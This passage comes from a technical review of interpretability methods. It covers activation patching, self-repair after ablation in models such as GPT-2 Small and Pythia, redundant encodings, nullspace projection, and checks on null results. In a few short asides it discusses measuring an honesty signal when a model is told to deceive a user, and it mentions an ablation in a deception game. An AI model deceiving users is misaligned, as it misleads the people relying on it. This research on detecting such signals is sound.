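| Capital of Australia: Canberra | Correctness and the city |
| Capital of Australia: Melbourne | The city only |
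| Host of the 2000 Olympics: Sydney | Correctness and the question |
| Capital of Canada: Ottawa | Correctness, the city, the country and perhaps the difficulty |

If corrections fall with the Canberra and Olympics donors but not with the Melbourne donor, the change in correctness probably explains the fall. The Ottawa donor is less useful because a fall in corrections with it could have several causes.

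If researchers write the answers themselves and insert "Canberra" where the model would almost never have written it, the model's activity at the line break may reflect how unlikely the answer was as well as whether it was correct. They can reduce this problem by sampling several of the model's answers to each question and pairing right ones with wrong ones. The test would then leave out questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

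Ahmad and colleagues started with 1,208 usable facts and made a false version of each by substituting another answer of the same type, keeping the subject and the rest of the wording the same. They kept only pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model. This filter makes it more likely that there is a signal to replace, but the results may not apply to facts the model doesn't know.

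An honesty signal requires different donors, because a statement can be false without being dishonest. Suppose a model is told to deceive a user and says that Australia's capital is Sydney. A donor in which it answers "Canberra" changes both the truth of the answer and the model's honesty. A better donor might use a prompt requesting a plausible wrong option for a quiz, where the model again writes "Sydney" but isn't deceiving anyone. The instructions still differ, so researchers would need to try several wordings of each.

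Close matches also limit interaction effects. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Vaidyanathan and colleagues showing that estimates from copied activations include these effects, which grow with the distance between the original and inserted activations. But Li and Janson point out that good pairs usually share almost all their tokens, and that such pairs may be difficult or impossible to construct for more general behaviours. Two long answers, one honest and one deceptive, may have no corresponding positions at which to exchange activations.

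### What resampling does not fix

Resampling with well-chosen donors keeps the inserted values realistic and helps researchers control which information changes, but it does not stop later components from responding to the change. McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda both used resample ablation to measure the self-repair described in the previous section, so unnatural values such as zero cannot fully explain it.

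Resampling also doesn't solve the problem of overdetermination. Even if researchers replace the value along the error direction with a perfectly matched one from a correct answer, the head that retrieves "Canberra" can still trigger the correction by itself.

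## Which components compensate, and whether they were already active

Several kinds of component can compensate for an ablation. Some attention heads take over the ablated component's function. Other heads, and some MLP neurons, oppose a signal in the intact model and stop opposing it once it is removed. The final normalisation rescales whatever remains. Researchers disagree about whether ablation recruits these components or only ends opposition that was already present, and the answer affects how to interpret a null result. Much of the evidence comes from one small model and one grammatical task.

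### The name-mover heads of GPT-2 Small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The paper scored the model by its margin, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3 percent of them.

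They traced most of this ability to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. Others carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from "John". Three name-mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number, then head number), then attend to the remaining name and raise its logit.

Two other groups of heads matter for self-repair. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, attend to the correct name and lower its logit. The backup name movers contribute little to the answer in the intact model but start copying the name when the ordinary name movers are ablated.

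### Backup heads

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablated all three name movers together. The margin on their prompts fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Someone who looked only at the margin would conclude that the name movers supply about a tenth of it.

To test whether the backups were limiting the drop in the margin, Gong and colleagues repeated the ablation while fixing the backups at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had gained, possibly because other components compensated for some of the loss. The backups' response also grew as they removed more of the name movers, while the response of randomly chosen heads stayed flat.

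The response depended on both which heads were removed and how much damage this did to the model. Gong and colleagues took 5,000 random sets of three heads and picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in effect on the output. Removing these sets did not expose the same backups. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) reports a similar result in image classifiers. Removing all the blocks of one type at once did up to 8.4 times as much damage as the total from removing each block alone, while scrambled disturbances of the same size compounded much less.

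The "backup" heads are already active in the intact model, despite their name, and add 0.57 to the margin there. Rushing and Nanda point out that these heads can also be seen moving names in more general text.

### Heads that suppress copying

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what head 10.7 does across ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers removed everything the head does except this copy suppression, 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

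On the name task, this suppression works against the right answer, because "Mary" is also a word copied from earlier in the sentence. Without the name movers, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, so heads 10.7 and 11.10 subtract less from the margin even though they apply the same rule as before. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers, these two heads accounted for 39 percent of the total rise in later components' contributions. The backup heads behaved differently, and McDougall and colleagues concluded that they work by another mechanism.

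### MLP layers and anti-erasure neurons

In the Chinchilla model, McGrath and colleagues found late MLPs that, like copy-suppressing heads, lower the leading token's logit and lower it less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda call the lowering "erasure" and its weakening "anti-erasure". In their example, an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$, for a total of $0.3x$. Ablating the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, and the formula for self-repair counts the other $0.7x$ as repair.

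This kind of self-repair happens only if the later component responds to the earlier one. If both respond separately to something further upstream, ablating the earlier one does not stop the later one from subtracting, so there is no self-repair.

A few neurons in each MLP can account for much of the repair. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Llama-7B and examined the final MLP, which has 11,008 neurons, on the tokens where the head mattered most. On more than 40 percent of these tokens, a single neuron restored at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. But these neurons change from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was in the top ten for repair on more than 16 percent of the tokens they checked. Researchers therefore can't disable anti-erasure by deleting a small fixed set of neurons. There is also no clean percentage for these neurons' share of the repair, because many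 others in the layer change slightly and partly cancel one another out.

### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Removing a head usually shrinks the divisor in the final normalisation, here from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$, because a head that supports the predicted token tends to point the same way as the rest of the residual stream vector. If nothing else responds, Rushing and Nanda show that the logit changes by

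$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}} .$$

Suppose the logit of "Correction" is 15, the head adds 2.0 to it, and $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the logit by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 2.0 = -1.74$ instead of $-2.0$, so rescaling repairs 0.26.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling restores around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat this as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement. Elsewhere they describe the 30 percent as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity from a share of the direct effect.

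Other measurements are much lower. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked in their true/false task to normalisation. One likely reason is that they measured the margin between answers, which is smaller than a single logit and so changes less when rescaled. A 2 percent increase adds 0.3 to a logit of 15 but only 0.05 to a margin of 2.5. They also swapped a signal for its opposite, which doesn't necessarily shorten the vector as deletion does.

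Rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same positive number, so their order stays the same, apart from the effect of small constants that some models add afterwards. Rescaling can therefore hide a loss from researchers who measure only one logit, but if a model always writes its top choice and "Correction" is no longer that choice, rescaling won't restore the correction.

### The mix in different models

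These mechanisms operate together, so researchers need to measure them in the same experiment to compare their sizes. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, did this while studying why compressing a language model sometimes does little damage. They set the outputs of the heads that retrieve the right name to zero and split the result into

$$H = D - R - B - N .$$

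$D$ is the direct contribution that the ablation removed, and $H$ is the fall in the margin. $R$ is the release, the amount by which copy-suppressing heads subtract less than before. $B$ is the net change in all the other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation.

When Gupta and colleagues ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 Small, the model repaired 0.97 logits. Release ($R$), in which suppressing heads subtract less, accounted for 0.32, the other heads and MLPs ($B$) for 0.51, and normalisation for 0.14. Release soon reaches its limit as more heads are ablated, because the suppressing heads subtract only 0.41 logits in the intact model, so it cannot add much more than that. With twenty or more heads ablated, $B$ was at least twice as large as $R$. They call $B$ the backup response, but it covers every remaining MLP, so it would include any anti-erasure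 neurons as well as heads that take over.

They repeated the measurement in six models from the Pythia family, removing similar amounts of direct contribution from each. Three of the results, in logits, show how much the mix varies:

| | 410M parameters | 1B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed ($D$) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Release of copy suppression ($R$) | 0.58 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
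| Other attention heads (part of $B$) | 0.17 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| MLPs (part of $B$) | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.07 |
| Normalisation ($N$) | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Fall in the margin ($H$) | −0.07 | −0.23 | 0.58 |

Both smaller models had a slightly larger margin after ablation than before, one mainly through release and the other through its remaining attention heads. The largest model recovered about a third of the lost margin. A share measured in one model is therefore a poor guide to the share in another, even within a family trained on the same data.

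The net figures can also understate how much individual heads matter. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the other attention heads restored a net 0.07 logits. When Gupta and colleagues fixed the 34 heads with the strongest helpful responses at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.30. They suggest that helpful and harmful responses may cancel out in the total, but they did not test this.

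### Recruited or released

Ahmad and colleagues argue that all these cases have the same explanation. Later components have fixed sensitivities to the signal, they propose, and most of those that seem to compensate were already counteracting it before the ablation. An ordinary ablation can't test this because it compares only two states, with the signal present and with it removed. A component that switches on at a threshold and one that changes gradually can look identical at those two points.

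They therefore varied the signal's strength in their true/false task. The score is the verdict margin, which is the average logit of several spellings of the right verdict minus the average for the wrong one. They set the one or two neurons that carry about half of the verdict to different doses $\lambda$, from +1 to −1 on the scale from the previous section. A dose of +1 is the original signal, 0 is neutral, and −1 is the value from the matching statement with the opposite truth value.

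At each dose they measured the contribution $E$ of one later neuron, or of one direction in the output of a head or MLP. To do so, they replaced its activation with the one it has on the matching statement and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. A positive $E$ means that it supports the right verdict and a negative $E$ that it opposes it. They found that the contributions approximately follow a straight line:

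$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda .$$

Here $\text{own}$ is the contribution that remains when the signal is neutral, and $\gamma$ is the sensitivity to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a component a counterweight if $\gamma$ is negative and a relay if it is positive. When Google's Gemma-2-9B judges true statements, one of its neurons has an $\text{own}$ of −0.33 and a $\gamma$ of −0.73. The neuron lowers the margin by 1.06 in the intact model and by 0.33 when the signal is neutral. In an ablation study, this 0.73 difference would count as repair. At a dose of −1, the neuron adds 0.40 to the margin because it opposes a signal for the wrong verdict.

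Of the 81 neurons and other directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a sensitivity reliably different from zero. Of those, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues could also partly predict the size of $\gamma$ from the weights alone, using how closely the vector that the signal's neuron writes matches the one that the later component reads (rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82). The match predicts which components respond most, but not the direction of their response.

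They then tested the law on GPT-2 Small's name task, varying the signal in name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Seven of the ten later heads they examined followed it, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppressing head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by a backup head at −0.13. They conclude that the backup behaviour Wang and colleagues reported was the release of a connection that was already active.

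### How far the evidence for release goes

The predictions at +½ and −½ fall between doses that Ahmad and colleagues had already used, so they show that the response is smooth but not that it is linear. Interpolating between the neighbouring measurements predicted these points better than the fitted line did, and the response levels off beyond a dose of −1. Each point is also an average over hundreds of statements, so a component's response could look smooth even if it switched on at a different threshold for each statement.

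The experiment covers one task and the single token that gives the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because their outputs promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" or "lie", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for the rest of the network.

A negative slope also doesn't show that a component opposed the signal in the intact model. Suppose $\text{own}$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is −1. The component contributes $1 - 1 = 0$ in the intact model and 1 when the signal is neutral. It is a dormant backup, but it still follows the law and counts as a counterweight. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small may be closer to this case, since as a group they slightly helped the right answer in Gong and colleagues' intact model. So part of the dispute is about terminology. The connection that makes a backup respond exists before the ablation, because ablation doesn't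 change the weights, but the backup may have had almost no effect on the output until then.

The two experiments on the name task also changed the name movers' contribution in different ways. Gong and colleagues deleted it, while Ahmad and colleagues shifted it from one name toward the other, so the later heads still received a signal that some name was about to be output. A backup that responds to the absence of any name might not activate in the second case.

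Gupta and colleagues provide more direct evidence that copy-suppressing heads and backup heads differ. In the Pythia models, they removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input of selected later heads. The copy-suppressing heads subtracted less, as expected under the release account. The backup heads, which had raised the margin after full ablation, hardly responded or lowered it slightly. They apparently respond to a change in the wider computation rather than to the direct loss of the retrieval heads' signal.

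This counts against the simplest version of the release account, in which every compensating component reads the missing signal directly. But backups might still respond gradually through an intermediate component, rather than switch on suddenly. For example, Ahmad and colleagues found that head 11.10 received much of the signal through head 10.7, and that it followed their law only once they also controlled head 10.7.

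Copy suppression and anti-erasure are better described as release. Recruitment still fits the evidence better for backup heads, although nobody has measured how these heads respond when the name movers' whole output is gradually removed.

### What each account predicts for an error signal

Suppose the error direction in the geography model adds 2.0 to the logit of "Correction". In one version of the model, an MLP subtracts 0.75 for every 1 the direction adds. In the other, a backup head does nothing until the direction's signal is removed, then adds 1.5.

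| Measurement | Model with a counterweight | Model with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Combined contribution in the intact model | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Fall after ablating the error direction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fall if the other component is also held at its original value | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rise if the error direction is twice as strong | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Ablation gives the same result in both models, but the result is misleading only in the backup model. With a counterweight, the signal's net contribution, after the opposition it provokes, is only 0.5. If that opposition cancelled the signal completely, a null result would correctly show that the error signal makes no net difference to the corrections on those prompts. With a backup, the signal supplies the whole 2.0, most of which ablation fails to detect.

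Holding the other component at its original value doesn't distinguish a counterweight from a dormant backup. With a counterweight, the MLP still subtracts 1.5 after the signal it was responding to has been removed, so the measured loss of 2.0 is four times the net contribution. Strengthening the signal does distinguish them, because a counterweight counteracts the increase while a dormant backup adds nothing. Researchers would need to keep the strengthened signal within its natural range, since Ahmad and colleagues found that their law fails outside the range they fitted.

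The risks from later training also differ between the accounts. Damage to the counterweight would lead the model to make more corrections, while damage to the backup would change nothing until the error signal was also lost.

The true/false task is the closest existing test of how models compensate for a lost truth signal, and the compensation was far from complete. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced the main verdict neurons' values with those from the opposite statement, the verdict margin fell by 53 to 57 percent, even though every counterweight was free to respond. This result supports the expectation that counterweights reduce the effect of ablating a truth signal, but it does not show them cancelling that effect completely. The models were also asked for a verdict, and a model that corrects itself unprompted may handle the signal differently.

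### Iterative inference

None of this explains why a network would develop compensation when nobody ablates it during training. Rushing and Nanda discuss a hypothesis called iterative inference, in which the residual stream holds a provisional answer and many layers adjust it to reduce the remaining error. A layer would add the right name if it were missing, or lower the prediction for a word that was predicted too strongly. Recruitment and release would then both be side effects of ordinary processing.

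When the backup heads in GPT-2 Small are given the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups begin to move names. This suggests that both groups respond to the same cue and that the name movers usually act on it first. Some heads also reduce their own output when they receive a copy of it as input, as if the copy signalled that the task was already done. One head in GPT-2 Medium did this when Rushing and Nanda added three times its output to its input.

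But other heads strengthen their output under the same treatment. Rushing and Nanda also observed informally that heads that continue repeated sequences don't seem to undergo self-repair, and some tasks depend on chains of specialised heads that later layers can't easily replace. They caution that some apparent repair may simply result from putting the network into states that never occur in normal use.

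Gupta and colleagues offer a related explanation for the stronger suppression in small models, which is that it may correct an overshoot in earlier layers. In the four smaller Pythia models, the right name's margin over the other name rises above its final value in the middle layers and then falls. In the two largest, the margin peaks at the output. However, the overshoot disappears when they compare the right name with the whole vocabulary instead of with the other name.

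If iterative inference is right, compensation should depend on what researchers remove. Ablating a name mover leaves the cue that a name is needed, so another head can respond to it. An error signal may itself be the cue that something needs correcting. If so, removing every copy of it would leave potential backups with nothing to respond to, and corrections should fall. Removing a head that acts on the error signal would leave the cue in place, so another head could still produce the correction.

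## Redundant copies and ablations that leave the information in place

The geography model could keep correcting itself after an ablation even if no later component changes its response. The line break may have held a second mark of error all along, along a direction that the researchers left alone. Or a later layer may work out afresh that "Sydney" is wrong and add the error direction back to the residual stream. People often call all of these compensation, but they need different remedies, and researchers can tell them apart by what they observe after the ablation:

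| What keeps the corrections going | New probe at the ablated layer | Error direction in later layers | Later components |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later component changes its response | Fails | Stays absent | At least one helps more, or opposes less, than in the intact run |
| A copy existed all along | Succeeds there or at another position | Stays absent | Can behave exactly as before |
| A later layer writes the direction again | Fails | Reappears | At least one adds the direction back |

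Several of these can happen at once. A layer that rewrites the signal also needs a source for it, such as the words "Australia" and "Sydney", which are still in the text. If that layer adds as much of the error direction in the intact run as in the ablated one, it writes the copy with or without the ablation. If it adds more in the ablated run, the ablation has also changed its response.

### Deleting a direction but not the information

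Directional ablation, $h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$, removes only the component of $h$ along $w$. Jiang gives a two-coordinate example in which information remains after ablation. Let $y$ be 1 after a wrong answer and 0 after a right one, and suppose the model stores it twice, as $h = (y, y)$. If the probe uses only the first coordinate, then $w = (1, 0)$ and the ablation gives $h' = (0, y)$. The original probe now receives 0 after every answer, but a new probe can read $y$ perfectly from the second coordinate.

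Ablating the first coordinate stops the corrections if later layers use that coordinate, but changes nothing if they use the second. The information survives in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model depends on it.

Ablating the direction of a probe that weights the two copies equally would remove both. If the probe gives them unequal weights $a$ and $b$, what remains is proportional to $(a - b)\,y$. Real copies differ in scale and noise, so unequal weights are probably common.

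Jiang trained small networks on three tasks to find out how often information survives. In the parity task, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In the permutation task, it tracks which of six possible orders three objects are in as they are rearranged. In the bracket task, it reports how deeply the current bracket is nested. The networks had four layers and vectors of 128 numbers, and included transformers, two versions of Mamba (a newer design that carries a running state along the text instead of using attention) and two older recurrent designs.

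After Jiang ablated the probe's direction, new probes came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 trained networks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy. When a probe had several possible answers, deleting every direction it used did not remove the information either. An ablation in a deception game, described in a later section, also left the truth readable.

The effect on the networks' own answers varied by task. On the bracket task, ablating one direction reduced task accuracy by close to a third, even though a new probe did as well as before. On the parity and permutation tasks, accuracy fell by less than 5 percent in the main results. Jiang concludes that such an ablation measures how sensitive a model is to losing one linear format, not whether it needs the information.

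### Removing every direction a probe can find

Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a more thorough method:

1. Train a linear probe to read the property from one layer's activations.
2. Remove the direction that the probe uses from all of those activations.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and remove its direction as well.
4. Repeat until a new probe does about as well as guessing.
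5. Run the model with all the collected directions removed at that layer.

If the columns of a matrix $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the collected directions, the final step computes

$$h' = h - QQ^{\top}h .$$

In the two-coordinate example, the second round finds the other copy, and nothing is left for a third probe to read.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) turned this procedure into a test of what information a model uses. The test subject was BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. With the target word visible, BERT predicted 94.1 percent of words correctly. Removing coarse part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) from its last layer meant removing 264 of 768 directions, which cut accuracy to 61.9 percent. Removing 264 random directions cut accuracy only to 89.7 percent.

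They also checked whether the ablation had removed something other than part of speech. When they supplied the correct part of speech as an extra input and retrained the output step, accuracy rose to 97.3 percent, so the missing property could account for the damage. Removing grammatical relations, such as subject and object, took 738 directions. In the same check, supplying the correct relations restored accuracy only to 73.8 percent, so this ablation had evidently removed other information as well.

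A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the more common answer, but removing this information did not hurt word prediction, which improved slightly. This result applies only to removal at the last step of the computation. When Elazar and colleagues hid the target word and removed the same information from the middle layers, predictions became slightly worse.

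### The reversal in Jiang's models

Jiang applied this test to the small networks and to two pretrained models that he had fine-tuned on the tasks, a transformer called Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. He measured the loss as a share of the model's advantage over guessing:

$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{\text{intact accuracy} - \text{ablated accuracy}}{\text{intact accuracy} - \text{chance}} .$$

A model that falls from 99 percent to 64 percent on parity, where guessing gives 50 percent, has a relative loss of 0.71.

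Ablating one direction lowered Pythia's performance on parity by at most 0.04 and had almost no effect on Mamba's. Removing up to 256 directions, chosen by iterative nullspace projection, lowered performance by 0.71 in Pythia and 0.89 in Mamba. Removing random subspaces with the same number of dimensions lowered it by only 0.024 and 0.013. Most of the models' performance on the task therefore depended on representations that had seemed unused when only one direction was ablated.

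The small networks showed the same reversal. On the parity and permutation tasks, nine of the ten combinations of task and network type had relative losses between 0.78 and 0.98, compared with at most 0.04 for random subspaces. But in an appendix, the drops from ablating a single direction on parity are 19 percent for the small Mamba and 32 percent for the small transformer, which doesn't match the figure of less than 5 percent in the main results. The contrast in the small networks may therefore be weaker than it looks.

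For the pretrained models, the losses varied widely across four fine-tuning runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia. The removal was also usually incomplete. New probes fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 runs, and on parity they still averaged 54 percent for Pythia and 64 percent for Mamba. Jiang therefore regards the measured losses as lower bounds on those that complete removal would cause.

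Removing so many directions can also do general damage. On the bracket task, removing a random subspace of 256 dimensions lowered Pythia's score by 0.42, because it was a third of the whole vector. Removing equal numbers of chosen and random directions also doesn't remove equal amounts of the model's activity, so some of the gap between chosen and random subspaces may come from other information in the chosen ones.

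A small Mamba network produced a more convincing null result. Removing 23 directions left a new probe with 51 percent accuracy on parity, but the network still solved the task. It evidently didn't need a linear encoding of parity at that layer, though this method can't rule out that it used a nonlinear one.

Nobody has shown that error or honesty signals in large language models have as many copies as parity does in these networks. Jiang's largest fine-tuned model had 410 million parameters, and the main tasks were formal exercises with exact answers. The results show that a null from ablating a single direction can be badly wrong, but they don't show how often to expect this.

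### Removing a direction at every layer

Later layers can restore information that an ablation removed from an earlier layer. Elazar and colleagues measured this by removing part-of-speech information from one BERT layer and training probes on the layers after it. When they removed it from any of the first seven layers and left the target word visible, the probes on later layers came within about 6 to 13 percentage points of their usual accuracy.

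Recovery was much weaker when they hid the word and removed the information from layer 2. Probes on later layers reached only 33 to 42 percent accuracy, compared with 32 percent for always guessing the most common part of speech. The visible word had probably let later layers calculate the part of speech again. But the procedure removes only linear information, so later layers may also have converted a surviving nonlinear encoding into a linear one.

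Some researchers remove a direction at every layer and token position to stop it from returning. Jisun (2026) did this in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control* with directions associated with empathy in three chat models of seven to nine billion parameters. The justification is that all layers share one residual stream, so the same direction can carry the signal at every layer.

This prevents a later layer from restoring the signal along that direction, but the model may encode the property along another one. Jisun found one direction for recognising another person's feelings when the models read a conversation, and a second when they wrote the reply. The two were close to perpendicular, with a cosine between 0.13 and 0.20, so removing one would leave about 98 percent or more of the other's length.

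If researchers remove the direction only at the end of each layer, an attention head can write it and the MLP in the same layer can use it before it disappears. Removing the direction at every layer also doesn't stop a backup head from taking over, and it can do more unrelated damage because the direction may carry something else in other layers. A fair comparison therefore requires removing random directions at every layer too, as Jisun did with five random directions.

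### The subspace illusion

An intervention can also go wrong in the opposite way, by changing behaviour through a route that the intact model does not use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies a number $x$ from input to output. Its three hidden values and its output are

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x .$$

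The first value varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero. The third carries the signal from the input to the output.

The direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ combines the ignored value with the dormant one. Suppose researchers run the network on $x = 1$ but copy in the part along $v$ from a run with $x = 5$. The difference in the ignored value pushes the dormant one away from zero, and the hidden values become $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is then $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if $v$ carried the input.

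Ablation can create the same illusion. Removing $v$ when $x = 1$ gives $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$, and the output falls to zero. A researcher might conclude that $v$ supplied the whole output, even though the third value still holds the signal unchanged.

The network can also produce a misleading null result. A probe could read $x$ along $(0, -1, 2)/\sqrt{5}$. When $x = 1$, ablating this direction gives $(1, 0.4, 0.2)$. The third value falls from 1 to 0.2, but the dormant second value rises from 0 to 0.4, so the output is still $2 \times 0.4 + 0.2 = 1$. This happens without any response from a later component, and without a second copy of $x$ that the output used.

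Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on the task of naming the indirect object. They used pairs of sentences with the two names in opposite orders. Copying the whole hidden activity of the layer 8 MLP from one sentence to the other slightly increased the margin for the right name. But copying only the part of that activity along a single direction, which they had trained to change the answer, cut the margin by 46.7 percent.

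They then deleted the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. This part cannot affect the model by itself, yet without it the effect shrank to 13.5 percent. By contrast, a direction they had trained in the residual stream cut the margin by 140.7 percent, enough to make the model favour the wrong name on average, and still cut it by 127.5 percent after a comparable deletion.

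Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction had activated a dormant route. They found directions with even stronger effects after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which suggests that such directions don't depend on what the MLP has learned. They recommend working in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a position passes through it.

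In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and see these effects as facts about the geometry of distributed representations. They argue that the deletion test would also reject the toy network's third value, which obviously carries the signal. The part of $(0, 0, 1)$ that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Using this shortened vector to copy in the value from $x = 5$ moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20 percent of the full change.

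That figure depends on leaving the vector shorter than length one. Rescaling it to length one restores the full change, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to increase the shortfall. It does the same for the supposedly illusory direction, because only one direction affects this network's single output. The deletion test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in the toy network, with or without rescaling. It can be more informative for a real MLP, whose output has hundreds of dimensions.

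Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because copying along the MLP direction flipped at most 4.2 percent of answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that shifts the margin by nearly half is significant even if it rarely changes the answer. Changing a model's behaviour by intervening along a trained direction does not by itself show that the intact model used that direction.

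### Checks on a null result

Suppose again that the geography model still makes 39 corrections after the ablation, down from 40. The researchers should first train a new probe on the ablated activations and test it on questions not used for training. They should repeat this at other positions, such as "Sydney", and in later layers. If a probe can still detect the error, they haven't shown that the model can make corrections without that information.

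The probe and the ablation must also act on the same vector. Jiang found that the software for Mamba returns the residual stream in two parts. Saving only one of them gives a vector that differs from the true one by about 31 percent in the middle layers and by more than 90 percent at either end. Correcting this mismatch overturned an earlier finding that the pretrained Mamba had no layer where ablating one direction did serious damage.

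Next, the researchers should measure how much the activations vary along the probe's direction. Before training a probe, people often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$. To convert the probe back to the original scale, they divide each of its weights by $\sigma_i$, so coordinates that barely vary can dominate the direction. Ablating the direction then changes the activations very little.

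This happened with the pretrained Mamba on parity. Its probe direction carried no more variance on average than a random one, so the near-zero effect of ablating it is not evidence about what the model used. Jiang interprets single-direction results only when the direction carries at least three times the variance of a random one.

Random controls should use the same number of directions as the ablation, apply in the same places, and ideally match it in variance. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) found a direction in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that predicted which of two ways the model would respond. Ablating this direction cut one response by more than half, while ablating a random direction of equal length changed nothing, so general damage is an unlikely explanation.

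The number of controls also matters. If $n$ of $N$ random directions do at least as much damage as the chosen one, the p-value is $(n + 1)/(N + 1)$. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.17 with five random directions, however large the effect, and 0.002 with 500.

A null result also needs a positive control, a change that the measurement should detect. In the geography model, the researchers could replace all the activity at the line break with activity from after a correct answer. If the model still made corrections, the researchers could learn little from ablating one direction there.

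Jisun applied this principle to a classifier that scores how well a reply shows understanding of another person's feelings. The classifier could not reliably separate 16 pairs of replies that differed in understanding but were equally warm. When adding the corresponding direction did not change the score, Jisun therefore called the effect "unmeasurable" rather than a null result.

The last check is sample size. Jalal-Kamali calculated the chance of detecting a behaviour that appears on 30 percent of prompts in one condition and never in the other, with the same prompts used in both. The test used a significance threshold of 0.001 because the study made 330 comparisons. A significant result therefore requires the behaviour to differ between conditions on at least 11 prompts. The chance of this is 1.7 percent with 20 prompts, 92 percent with 50 and more than 99.99 percent with 100.

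Testing the same questions with and without the ablation also makes an effect easier to detect in the geography model, but only if few outcomes change at random. If the ablation stops 10 corrections and causes no new ones, the two-sided p-value is 0.002. If it stops 20 and causes 10 new ones, the net loss is still 10, but the p-value is 0.10.

The researchers should also report the largest effect that their data cannot exclude. If they had used a separate set of 100 wrong answers for each test, 40 corrections before the ablation and 39 after it would give a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of about 15 corrections to a gain of about 13. Even with that result, the error direction could be responsible for more than a third of the corrections.

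## Path-specific ablation, joint ablation and restoration

Researchers can test whether a backup hid the effect of an ablation by stopping the backup from responding, by removing the backup and the signal together, or by adding the signal to a run that lacks it and checking whether the behaviour appears.

### Path patching

In path patching, researchers change what one component, the sender, passes to chosen receivers. All other components still get the sender's original output. Wang and colleagues introduced the method for attention heads in their work on how GPT-2 Small names the indirect object. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of routes through a network. For one sender, the steps are:

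1. Run the model on the original prompt and save every component's output.
2. Run it on a counterfactual prompt, such as the same question with the right answer, and save the sender's output.
3. Recompute each receiver as if the sender had produced its counterfactual output, with all the receiver's other inputs at their original values.
4. Insert the receivers' new outputs into a run on the original prompt and read the logits.

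In the last step, researchers also choose whether to let components after the receivers respond. Holding those components at their original outputs isolates a single route. If they can respond, the measured effect includes their normal processing of the receivers' output, but also any repair.

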